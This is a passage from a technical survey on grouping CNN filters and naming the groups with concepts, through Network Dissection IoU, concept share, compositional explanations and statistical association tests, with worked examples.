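With ten filters listed per patch, silencing the filters in a class's rules lowered VGG-16's average accuracy on that class from 71.6 to 45.7 per cent, while silencing ten random filters lowered it only to 71.4. In ResNet-50, silencing the rules' filters lowered accuracy from 76.1 to 68.6 per cent, and silencing random ones had almost no effect. But an earlier method by Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, which doesn't search for sets of filters, lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 50.5 per cent by silencing about half as many filters. These results show that the mined filters matter to the network, but not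 that they needed to be mined as sets.

Mining groups filters that rank highly together, whether or not their maps match within the patch. It can therefore join a pillow filter to a headboard filter, which cosine similarity would keep apart, but it may also join filters for things that merely tend to be close together. Some sets span several classes. In ResNet-50, filters 1583 and 1634 occurred together for Siberian huskies, malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, which suggests a shared visual pattern. Another ResNet-50 set covered fish and two pictures from the class "ambulance".

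### Training the network so that groups form

Someone who is free to retrain the network can decide on the groups in advance. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide each layer into groups of equal size before training, then add three penalties to the usual objective. The first makes filters in the same group respond in the same regions. It converts each map into values between 0 and 1 and applies the distance

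D(ψ₁, ψ₂) = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁ / (‖ψ₁‖₁ + ‖ψ₂‖₁ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁)

which equals 1 − IoU when the maps contain only zeros and ones. The second penalty discourages a filter from responding far from the centre of its active region. The third, a block norm, adds up the overall size of each group's weights, and encourages the network to rely on a few groups.

The researchers counted how many different Broden concepts matched at least one filter, and added up the counts over the layers tested:

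| Network and training images | Ordinary training | All three penalties | Change in top-1 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 185 | −0.7 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 141 | −1.2 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 315 | 332 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | 266 | −1.2 |

Most of the gain in the first row came from the block norm, which alone raised the count of distinct concepts from 130 to 173. The penalties that make filters agree and keep their responses compact added only 12 more. For VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the count in the last convolutional layer fell from 89 to 83. This count is also an odd test of grouping, because it doesn't check whether the filters in a group match the same concept.

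Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to make each individual filter respond to a single object part, such as a cat's head, wherever it appears. They assign each filter to the class that activates it most and give it a set of templates, one for each position on the feature map, with a peak at that position and lower values around it. Another template, negative everywhere, represents the part's absence. Their loss rewards a filter for matching one of the peaked templates on images of its own class and the negative template on all other images.

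The researchers scored each filter by the share of images in which it overlapped a part's mask with an IoU above 0.2, using the part it matched most often. For networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16 and from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet. VGG-16's accuracy on these tasks fell from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent, but on a task with six animals it rose from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier.

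This method doesn't define groups, but filters with the same class and part form natural ones. Many filters may share both, since those in these networks mostly came to respond to animals' heads. The templates also exclude patterns without a compact shape, such as sky or wallpaper. Shen and colleagues designed their training method partly to remove that limit. It uses no templates and instead rewards filters for resembling the others in their group.

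Other methods tie groups to classes instead of parts. *PICNN* (2023) describes a network with a second pathway, where the classifier must recognise a class using only the maps from that class's filters. Sawant and Krejčí describe Elite BackProp, which, for each class, penalises strong activity in all but a small set of "elite" filters. Such groups are useful for short rules about classes but less useful for finding concepts, because a bed filter that helps to recognise both bedrooms and hotel rooms does not clearly belong to either class's group.

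### Checking a grouping before naming it

A grouping can be poor even if every group later gets a plausible label, so it should be checked before the groups are labeled. Padalkar and Gupta attribute their shorter rule sets to "better features" from grouping. But they compare groups with single filters, so the improvement could come from grouping similar filters or simply from averaging any set of filters.

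The simplest stability check is to split the images into two halves at random and form the groups separately on each, so that no image can be in both top-ten lists. If a filter's group is {P, Q, S, T} on one half and {P, Q, S, V} on the other, the groups share three of the five filters that appear in either, an overlap of 0.6. NeurFlow's test with different numbers of patches is easier to pass, because a neuron's top 30 patches are all among its top 50. A stable group could still be useless, for example if its filters respond weakly everywhere.

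Random groups of the same size show the effect of averaging alone. Each should contain the filter at the centre of the real group, because otherwise the comparison partly measures how good that one filter is. The other members should have typical norms similar to those of the filters they replace, since a layer may contain many filters that barely activate, and including these would make the random groups too easy to beat.

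Random groups also give a baseline for scores that have no natural scale. For example, Shen and colleagues maximise in training the total similarity within a group divided by the total similarity between its members and the whole layer, where similarity is correlation plus 1. If eight filters in a layer of 512 correlate at 0.6 with each other and at zero with the rest, their score is only 0.026, but eight unrelated filters would score 0.018.

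The last check is whether the group does better than its best member. This needs something to predict, but the scene class of each image will do, and it is available before anyone consults a mask. After rescaling the members' norms to the same spread, the correlation between their average and the class is

r_group = r̄ / √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

where m is the number of members, r̄ is their average correlation with the class, and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of members. For a group of four:

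| Members' correlations with the class | ρ | Group's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

In the first row, averaging cancels noise, and the group does clearly better than any member. In the second, the filters are so alike that they share most of their noise, and averaging cancels little of it. In the third, three weak members dilute a strong one. A strict similarity threshold therefore tends to produce groups that are safe but add little, while a loose one risks diluting the best filter.

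Choosing the best filter in a group and scoring it on the same images tends to inflate its score, because the highest of several noisy correlations is partly luck. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by choosing the best filter on training images and scoring it on validation images, and the same split works here. If that filter still scores best on the validation images, it should have its own column in the table.

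## Comparing where a group responds with where a concept lies

Once a grouping has passed these checks, a researcher can name each group by comparing its activation maps with segmentation masks to find the concept that appears where the group responds. Bau and colleagues introduced this comparison for single filters in Network Dissection. Padalkar and Gupta adapted it to groups but used a different score, and the same group can get a different name depending on which score is used.

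### Network Dissection's score

For each filter, Network Dissection has six steps:

1. Run all the annotated images through the network and collect every value in the filter's activation maps.
2. Choose a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.
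4. Mark the pixels at or above the threshold as the filter's active region.
5. Compute the IoU of the active region with every concept's mask.
6. Label the filter with the highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

With M for the active region and L for the concept's mask in image x, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Both sums run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no labels of the concept's type (no part labels, for example). Suppose a filter is active in 10 cells of a bedroom image, and 8 of them fall on a lamp that fills 10 cells. The IoU for that image alone is 8/12, or 0.67. If a lamp fills 8 cells in a second bedroom image and the filter has no active cells there, the overlap is still 8, but the union grows to 20 and the IoU drops to 0.40. Each lamp the filter misses therefore lowers its score.

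A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the activation threshold limits the IoU a filter can reach. The active region takes up about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a concept covers a share p of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of p and 0.005 divided by the larger of the two. For walls that cover 20 per cent of a set of indoor scenes, this is 0.025, so no filter could count as a wall detector. Nor could any filter reach the cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels.

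If the active region were unrelated to where the concept lies, the expected IoU would be about 0.005p / (0.005 + p − 0.005p), which never exceeds 0.005. The cut-off is therefore at least eight times the chance level. But that level is an average, and a rare concept that appears in only a few images could score much higher by chance, because neighbouring pixels are not independent and the best of 1,197 scores is partly luck.

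Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, raise this worry about small IoU scores. They also tested Network Dissection on the output neurons of trained networks, where each neuron's meaning is known in advance. It named 95 per cent correctly in two segmentation networks, but only 19 to 20 per cent in three ImageNet classifiers. Their own score, which compares activations across images, was right for 73 to 87 per cent of the classifiers' outputs. But a classifier's output is a single number with no location, which makes it a hard case for a score based on overlap, so the classifier results are rather weak evidence about convolutional filters.

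A filter can also detect a concept well despite a low IoU. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, this time with the top 1 per cent of values as the active region. One filter matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The filter evidently responds to aeroplanes, but its active region does not match their outlines closely.

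### How many filters get a label, and how good the labels are

In that VGG-16, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours at the 0.04 cut-off. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the original method, ranks five families of network by how many distinct concepts their last layers match. From most to fewest, they are ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG matches the most concepts relative to its number of filters. Networks trained on scenes match more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

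This ranking hardly changes with the cut-off, which is reassuring for comparisons between networks. But whether an individual filter counts as a detector can still depend on the cut-off. For example, a filter with an IoU of 0.045 is a detector at a cut-off of 0.04 but not at 0.05.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images, with the regions where a filter responded most strongly highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The comparison covers only filters that people had already managed to describe, 194 of 256 in the last layer, so the share of good labels across all filters is probably lower.

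Zhou and colleagues report that, in the last layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the labels on object filters but 39 per cent on texture filters. Some of the disagreements are understandable. For one filter, the automatic label was "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". Both describe the same stripes, but "horizontal lines" would also lead us to expect a response to window blinds.

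### Labels that combine several concepts

A filter that responds to horizontal lines wherever they occur needs a broader label than any single object name. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, build such labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. They still score each label by IoU.

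There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, joins each to every other concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results and repeats. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

Network Dissection labelled one filter "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer label, a formula of ten terms that includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The filter seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single-concept label.

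Mu and Andreas judged that the formulas for 69 per cent of 128 filters described a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent joined at least some unrelated concepts. Even the meaningful formulas could be hard to read. The filter with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

Longer formulas need some caution, because allowing more terms can raise the best possible IoU but never lower it. A ten-term formula will fit some chance patterns in the dataset, so, like learned weights, it needs to be scored again on images that weren't used to find it.

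Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find it. The search computes upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could still reach, and discards those that can't lead to the best one. On Broden's masks, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9 per cent of the filters tested in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. The difference in IoU was small. For the affected ResNet filters, the optimal search raised the average from 0.073 to 0.077.

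Beam search and the optimal search sometimes return explanations that differ in meaning but have the same score. Beam search described one filter as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the masks equally well without suggesting that the filter ignores them.

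All these labels describe only a filter's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a filter's non-zero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and find a formula for each range. This shows whether a filter that responds strongly to beds also responds weakly to sofas. But scores from different ranges are not comparable. In a later test on 512 filters with hand-made masks, the average IoU was 0.219 for the weakest range and 0.070 for the strongest. The weakest range covers much more of the image, and the search often returns the same uninformative formula there for many filters.

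### How NeSyFOLD-G names a group

Padalkar and Gupta work with whole groups and only with the images that activate them most. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Among the images that have masks, take those with the highest group norms.
2. Enlarge each member's activation map to the size of the image and use it as a stencil, keeping the pixels where the map is not zero.
3. For each concept in the image, count the kept pixels that show it and divide by the number of kept pixels.
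4. Average each member's scores over the images.
5. Average the results over the members.
6. Name the group after the highest-scoring concept, together with any other whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest.

They illustrate the margin with a group that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. The table adds invented scores for two filters and two images that lead to these averages:

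| | Cabinets | Door | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1, image 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Filter 1, image 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Filter 2, image 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Filter 2, image 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Group | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a margin of 0.1, the group is named "cabinets1_door1". The number distinguishes groups with the same concept, so the next group for cabinets gets "cabinets2". With a margin of 0.05, which Padalkar and Gupta used for their published rule sets, the name is just "cabinets". The joint name is probably the better description here, since filter 1 matches doors more closely in one of the two images.

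A fixed margin tends to give the longest names to the vaguest groups. If a group's best scores are 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07, a margin of 0.05 admits all four concepts. A margin set as a fraction of the top score would avoid this. A margin of 20 per cent would admit only the top two concepts here, and would admit both cabinets and doors in the example above.

Several details of the algorithm affect the result. Padalkar and Gupta do not state how many top images they use, so anyone repeating the work has to choose a number and should check whether the names change with a different one. The formula counts every non-zero pixel equally, so a barely active pixel counts as much as the most active one unless the map is thresholded first. Each image also has equal weight, regardless of the size of its active region. If 10 active pixels in one image all show a lamp and 90 in another all show a wall,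 averaging over the images gives 0.5 for each, whereas pooling the pixels gives 0.1 for the lamp and 0.9 for the wall.

Padalkar and Gupta call their score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the active region alone, not by the union of the active region and the concept. Their score is therefore a concept share, the fraction of the active region that shows the concept. La Rosa and colleagues pool the same ratio over the dataset, call it "activation coverage", and treat it as separate from IoU.

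### A large wall and a small lamp

The difference matters most for a small object in front of a large one. Here is an invented bedroom, with a filter's active region beside it:

```
W W W W W W W      . . . . . . .
W L L W W W W      . # # # . . .      W  wall
W L L W W W W      . # # # . . .      L  lamp
W W W W W W W      . # # # . . .      B  bed
W W W B B B B      . . . . . . .      F  floor
F F B B B B B      . . . . . . .
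F F F F F F F      . . . . . . .      #  active
```

The active region has 9 cells, of which 4 show the lamp and 5 show the wall. In the whole image, the lamp fills 4 cells and the wall fills 27.

| | Concept share | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/31 = 0.16 |
| Lamp | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

NeSyFOLD-G's score would name this filter "wall", and even a margin of 0.1 would leave the lamp out. IoU would name it "lamp".

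The lamp describes this filter better than the wall does, at least for this image. The wall fills 27 of the 49 cells, or 55 per cent, so a filter that responded equally everywhere would have almost the same wall share. The lamp fills 8 per cent of the image but 44 per cent of the active region. A concept's share of the active region means little unless we compare it with the concept's share of the whole image.

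Such cases are probably common. Because a late filter has a wide receptive field, its active region tends to extend beyond a small object onto whatever surrounds it, which indoors is often a wall. This, along with the missing label for tiles, could help explain why NeSyFOLD-G labelled filters for bathrooms "wall".

IoU can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose that on a 14 × 14 map a filter responds to a patch of patterned wallpaper. Its 10-cell active region covers 8 of the wall's 100 cells and both cells of a lamp. The lamp's IoU is 2/10, or 0.20, and the wall's is 8/102, or 0.08, so the filter gets the name "lamp" although four-fifths of its active region lies on the wall.

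A third ratio makes these errors easier to spot. Dividing the overlap by the concept's own area gives the concept coverage, which La Rosa and colleagues call "detection accuracy". The three are related by

1 / IoU = 1 / share + 1 / coverage − 1

so IoU is never higher than the lower of the other two. In the wallpaper example, the wall has a share of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.08, which describes a filter that responds almost entirely to walls but only to a small portion of them. The lamp has a share of 0.2 and a coverage of 1. Reporting share and coverage separately takes no more computation and preserves a distinction that IoU hides.

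To use IoU for a group, a researcher has to decide what the group's active region is. Averaging the members' separate scores, as NeSyFOLD-G does with concept share, can underrate a group. If two filters cover different halves of a bed, each has an IoU of 0.5, and so does their average, even though their combined region matches the bed exactly. A researcher could instead rescale the members' maps to the same range, average them, and apply Network Dissection's steps to the result. This combines two published methods, but Bau and colleagues and Padalkar and Gupta each tested only their own method, not the combination.

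### Parts and the objects that contain them

Wheels are parts of cars, so in a dataset such as Broden every wheel pixel on a car also has the label "car". The concept share for "wheel" can therefore never be higher than the share for "car". If a filter responds to the wheels and nothing else, both shares are 1.

IoU can favour the part, but the result depends on how tightly the filter's active region fits it. Suppose a car fills 40 cells and its wheels 6 of them. The active region includes all the wheels and stays within the car:

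| Active cells | Wheel share | Car share | Wheel IoU | Car IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The label changes from "wheel" to "car" when the active region exceeds √(6 × 40), or about 15.5 cells. A filter that responds only because of the wheels would be mislabeled "car" if blurring spread its map's active region past that size.

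Overlap alone can't settle such cases, so the researcher needs a rule, chosen before looking at the scores. One option is to compare the part's share of the active region with its share of the whole object. Wheels fill 15 per cent of this car but 30 per cent of the 20-cell active region, so they are twice as common there as they would be if the group responded evenly across the car. If this ratio exceeds a fixed value, such as 1.5, the group gets the part's name. This simple calculation is not a published rule, and the choice of value is a matter of judgement. A combined name such as "car, mostly wheels" may be the most accurate.

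At the resolution of a late layer, very small parts can have too low an IoU to pass the cut-off. Suppose one cell in one of VGG-16's last maps, where cells are 16 pixels apart, has a value of 8 and all the cells around it are zero. After bilinear interpolation, the region above a threshold of 2 covers about 410 pixels. A doorknob of 4 × 4 pixels inside that region has an IoU of at most 16/410, or 0.039, which is just below Network Dissection's cut-off, even if the filter responds only to doorknobs. If every non-zero pixel counts as active, the region grows to 32 × 32 pixels and the IoU falls below 0.02.

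A slightly earlier layer may suit parts better. In the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, the number of matched parts was highest two layers before the last, at 25 compared with 22 in the last layer. The earlier layer had far fewer matched object classes, 28 compared with 51. The maps in both layers are the same size, so resolution doesn't explain the difference.

An older study, *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), found few parts even though it did far more to improve the filters' detections. It treated every local peak in a filter's map as a possible detection and drew a box around the filter's receptive field. These boxes were usually much too large for a part such as an ear, so the study trained a regression for each pair of filter and part to shift and resize the box. A search algorithm also chose the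 best combination of filters for each part. A detection counted as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box drawn around the real part.

Only 34 of the 105 parts had convincing detectors in an AlexNet trained to detect objects. These were mostly large parts or ones that help to identify the object, such as torsos, heads and wheels. Deeper networks such as VGG-16 had more detectors, and networks trained on scenes had fewer.

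They also asked people to look at each filter's ten strongest images for each class of object and name what the highlighted regions had in common. On average, 7 per cent of filters matched a part of the object and about 10 per cent matched something else, such as a colour or several parts together, but most matched nothing consistent. Among the roughly nine filters that contributed most to recognising each class, 40 per cent matched a part. Filters that matter to the network's answer may therefore be easier to name than the rest. This is encouraging for rule extraction because a rule learner keeps only the most useful columns.

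The study tested an older network and used boxes instead of masks, so its figures don't carry over to current methods. It still shows that a part can be obvious to people and appear in thousands of images without any filter reliably detecting it.

### Where the masks come from

Broden combines several collections that different teams annotated for different purposes. The number of examples varies widely from one type of label to another:

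| Type of label | Source | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | ADE20K | 38 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Object | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Colour | generated by a program | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and kept every label with at least ten images. Ten images are very few for measuring an overlap. The part labels also have gaps. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that Pascal-Part has no label for car door handles.

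NeSyFOLD-G takes its masks from ADE20K, which has a few annotated images for each type of scene in its training data. Padalkar and Gupta had no masks for traffic signs or handwritten digits, so they left those rules unlabelled. Masks from a different subject are a poor substitute. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compared a bird-identification network with ADE20K's indoor and street scenes, and one of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, which is high by the usual standards. The network's training images contain no pool tables, so the label does not explain how it recognises birds.

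A segmentation network can produce masks without human annotators. Bau and colleagues (2020) used one that could mark 1,825 concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin used an open-vocabulary model, which is more flexible because the user supplies the list of names and the model assigns each pixel to the name that fits it best. If a concept is missing, the user can add it to the list and run the model again. For example, one filter seemed to respond to shop windows, but the closest ADE20K label was "trade name". Adding the missing concepts gave the filter a more suitable label and a higher IoU.

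To test how much automatic masks change the results, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the 512 filters in the last layer of a ResNet-18 twice, once with ADE20K's own masks and once with automatic masks made from the same list of names. They divided each filter's activations into five ranges and compared the concepts in the formulas for each range. From the weakest range to the strongest, the two versions shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of the concepts. Agreement was lowest in the strongest range, which researchers usually use to interpret a filter.

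Some differences were errors, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. In other cases the two labels were similar, as with a filter that was labelled "CD player" using the human masks and "video player" using the automatic ones. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute mismatches in 12 per cent of the concepts to different levels of detail, as with "mountain" and "hill". In another 17 per cent, the mismatched concepts appeared together in more than half of the relevant images. The remaining 19 per cent had little or no such connection, and neither set of masks seemed to include a suitable label for what the filter responded to.

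The automatic masks gave scores at least as high as the human masks did. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.079 for the automatic masks and 0.070 for the human ones. In a survey of 100 people, both sets of labels scored 3.53 out of 5 for matching the highlighted regions, and the automatic labels did slightly better on precision and relevance. For the bird network, automatic labels chosen from a list of names suited to birds scored 4.30 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for labels taken from ADE20K.

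A higher IoU does not prove that the automatic masks are more accurate. The model that draws them is also a neural network and may confuse the same objects as the network under study. If both mistake tanks for arcade machines, the overlap will be high even though the label is wrong. The comparison also measures how much the labels disagree, not the share of pixels that the segmentation model got wrong.

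Errors in a mask's label matter more than errors in its outline, because a late layer's activation map is too coarse to follow an outline. Anyone using automatic masks could draw masks by hand for a small random sample of images, count how often the segmentation model mislabels each concept, and drop the concepts it often confuses before labelling any filter groups. The sample should include images in which the model found nothing, because missed lamps and false lamps both lower a lamp detector's score.

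## Testing association across images

Unlike an overlap score, an association test ignores where a group of filters responds within an image. It compares the group's responses across whole images, such as those that show a bathtub and those that don't. This suits rule extraction because the test and the rule learner both use only one value per image for each group. It also suits groups whose active regions are too blurred to match an object's outline.

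Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the group and the concept were unrelated. The p-value depends on both the number of images and the strength of the association, so a researcher also needs an effect size, which measures strength alone.

### Building the concept table

Turning masks into a concept table takes four steps:

1. Resize and crop each mask exactly as the network resizes and crops the image. Copy the label of the nearest pixel instead of averaging, because the average of label 5 (bed) and label 7 (lamp) is label 6, which may be a bathtub.
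2. Calculate each concept's area share, its fraction of the mask's pixels.
3. For a presence column, write 1 if the share reaches a chosen minimum and 0 if the concept is absent.
4. Leave the entry blank if nobody annotated that type of concept in the image. A street photograph without part labels may still contain wheels.

The minimum area keeps stray pixels at the edge of a mask from counting as an object. One cell of a 14 × 14 activation map covers 1/196 of the image, or about 0.5 per cent. This is a sensible minimum for VGG-16's last convolutional layer, though not a published standard. Images where the concept appears but covers less than the minimum are neither clear positives nor clear negatives, so it is simplest to leave them out of that concept's test.

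The choice of test depends on the form of the two columns:

| Group column | Concept column | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive | Present or absent | Chi-squared or Fisher's exact | Phi, odds ratio, lift |
| Group norm | Present or absent | Mann-Whitney U | AUC, Cliff's delta |
| Group norm | Area share | Correlation test | Pearson or Spearman correlation |
| Active or inactive | Area share | Mann-Whitney U on the shares | AUC, Cliff's delta |

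### Active groups and present concepts

Suppose 200 of 1,000 room images show a bathtub, a filter group is active in 180, and both are true of 120. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both in 180 × 200 / 1,000 = 36 images. The table gives the expected counts in brackets.

| | Bathtub | No bathtub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 120 (36) | 60 (144) | 180 |
| Inactive | 80 (164) | 740 (656) | 820 |
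| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Every cell differs from its expected count by 84, so χ² = 84² × (1/36 + 1/144 + 1/164 + 1/656), or about 299. For a 2×2 table, any value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value here is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

Three effect sizes describe the same table:

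- Phi is the correlation between the two columns of zeros and ones. It equals √(χ² / n), here √(299 / 1,000) = 0.55.
- The odds ratio compares the odds of a bathtub in active images, 120 to 60, with the odds in inactive ones, 80 to 740. It is 18.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12.6 to 27.2.
- Lift is the number of images with both divided by the number expected by chance, 120 / 36 = 3.3.

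Lift is the easiest measure to explain. Bathtubs appear in 67 per cent of the active images (the concept share) and in 20 per cent of all images, so they are 3.3 times as common in the active images as in the full set. But lift doesn't show that the group missed 80 of the 200 bathtub images, so the four counts are worth publishing along with any score. None of these numbers can distinguish a response to the bathtub from a response to the rest of the bathroom.

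Because χ² = n × phi², a trivial association can have a very small p-value when the set of images is large. With 10,000 images, a phi of only 0.05 gives a χ² of 25 and a p-value below one in a million.

The chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when an expected count falls below about 5. Fisher's exact test avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one, with the row and column totals fixed. Suppose four of 20 images contain a bathtub, the group is active in five, and three images have both, where we would expect one by chance. The chi-squared test gives p = 0.010, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.032. Most concepts in a scene dataset are rare, so many pairs will need the exact test.

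### Group norms and present concepts

Keeping the norms continuous removes the need to choose an activation threshold. The Mann-Whitney U test pairs every image that shows the concept with every image that doesn't, and U is the number of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher norm.

Suppose four images with a bathtub have norms of 9, 8, 7 and 4, and six without one have norms of 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The first three bathtub norms are each larger than all six of the others, and the fourth is larger than four of them, so U = 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 22 out of 24 pairs. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten images show the bathtub. If the norms had nothing to do with bathtubs, all 210 would be equally likely. Only four give a U of 22 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 4 / 210 ≈ 0.019.

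Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher norm than a random image without it, here 22 / 24 = 0.92. A value of 0.5 means no association. Cliff's delta puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

δ = 2 × AUC − 1

In the example, δ is 0.83. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) calls an effect negligible below 0.147, small below 0.330, medium below 0.474 and large from 0.474 up. These cut-offs correspond to AUCs of about 0.57, 0.67 and 0.74. They are conventions, and a "large" effect can still leave many errors. At an AUC of 0.74, if each image with the concept is paired with each image without it, the image without the concept has the higher norm in about a quarter of the pairs.

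AUC and delta depend only on the order of the norms, so rescaling a column changes neither. Ties matter because a rectified filter can give exactly zero for many images. Bykov and colleagues define AUC by counting only strictly higher values, so a filter that gives zero for every image has an AUC of 0. The usual convention counts a tie as half a pair, which gives such a filter an AUC of 0.5.

With this convention, delta also works for a binary column, where it equals the share of concept images in which the group is active minus the share of other images in which it is active. In the bathtub table, that is 120/200 − 60/800 = 0.525. A researcher can compare delta for the norms with delta for the binary version to see how much of the association was lost by applying the threshold.

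### Group norms and area

When the concept column holds area shares, correlation is the natural measure. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with the other, even along a curve. Spearman is usually the better choice here because the L2 norm grows with the square root of an object's area when the strength per cell is constant, and because a single image with an enormous norm can dominate the Pearson correlation.

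Most images contain none of a given concept, and these zeros can mislead. Here are eight invented images, four of them with a bed:

| Bed share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group norm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Across all images, the group's norm correlates with bed area (Pearson 0.84, Spearman 0.83) because the group responds to the presence of a bed, whatever its size. Among the four images with a bed, both correlations are zero. An analysis can separate the effects of presence and size by testing presence across all images, then correlating norm with area only among the images that show the concept.

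Concepts also divide a fixed image area, so a bed that fills half the picture leaves less room for wall. A group that responds only to beds will therefore tend to correlate negatively with wall area, even if walls have no effect on it.

### Why images are the independent units

Counting pixels instead of images in the two-by-two table would make almost any association significant. A thousand masks of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 50 million labelled pixels, and these tests assume that entries are independent. Pixels in one image are far from independent, because each cell of VGG-16's last maps covers about 256 pixels once the map is enlarged, neighbouring cells have overlapping receptive fields, and the whole image shares the same room, camera and lighting.

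We can estimate the damage. If each image contributes m cells, and two cells of the same image correlate on average at r₁ in the group's response and r₂ in whether they show the concept, then the average χ² for an unrelated pair grows from 1 to about

1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂

With 196 cells and both correlations at 0.3, this comes to 18.6. About 65 per cent of unrelated pairs would pass a test that should pass only 5 per cent. Treating each image as one entry removes the problem, as long as the images are independent. Successive video frames, several photographs of one bedroom, or flipped copies of a picture should count as a single entry.

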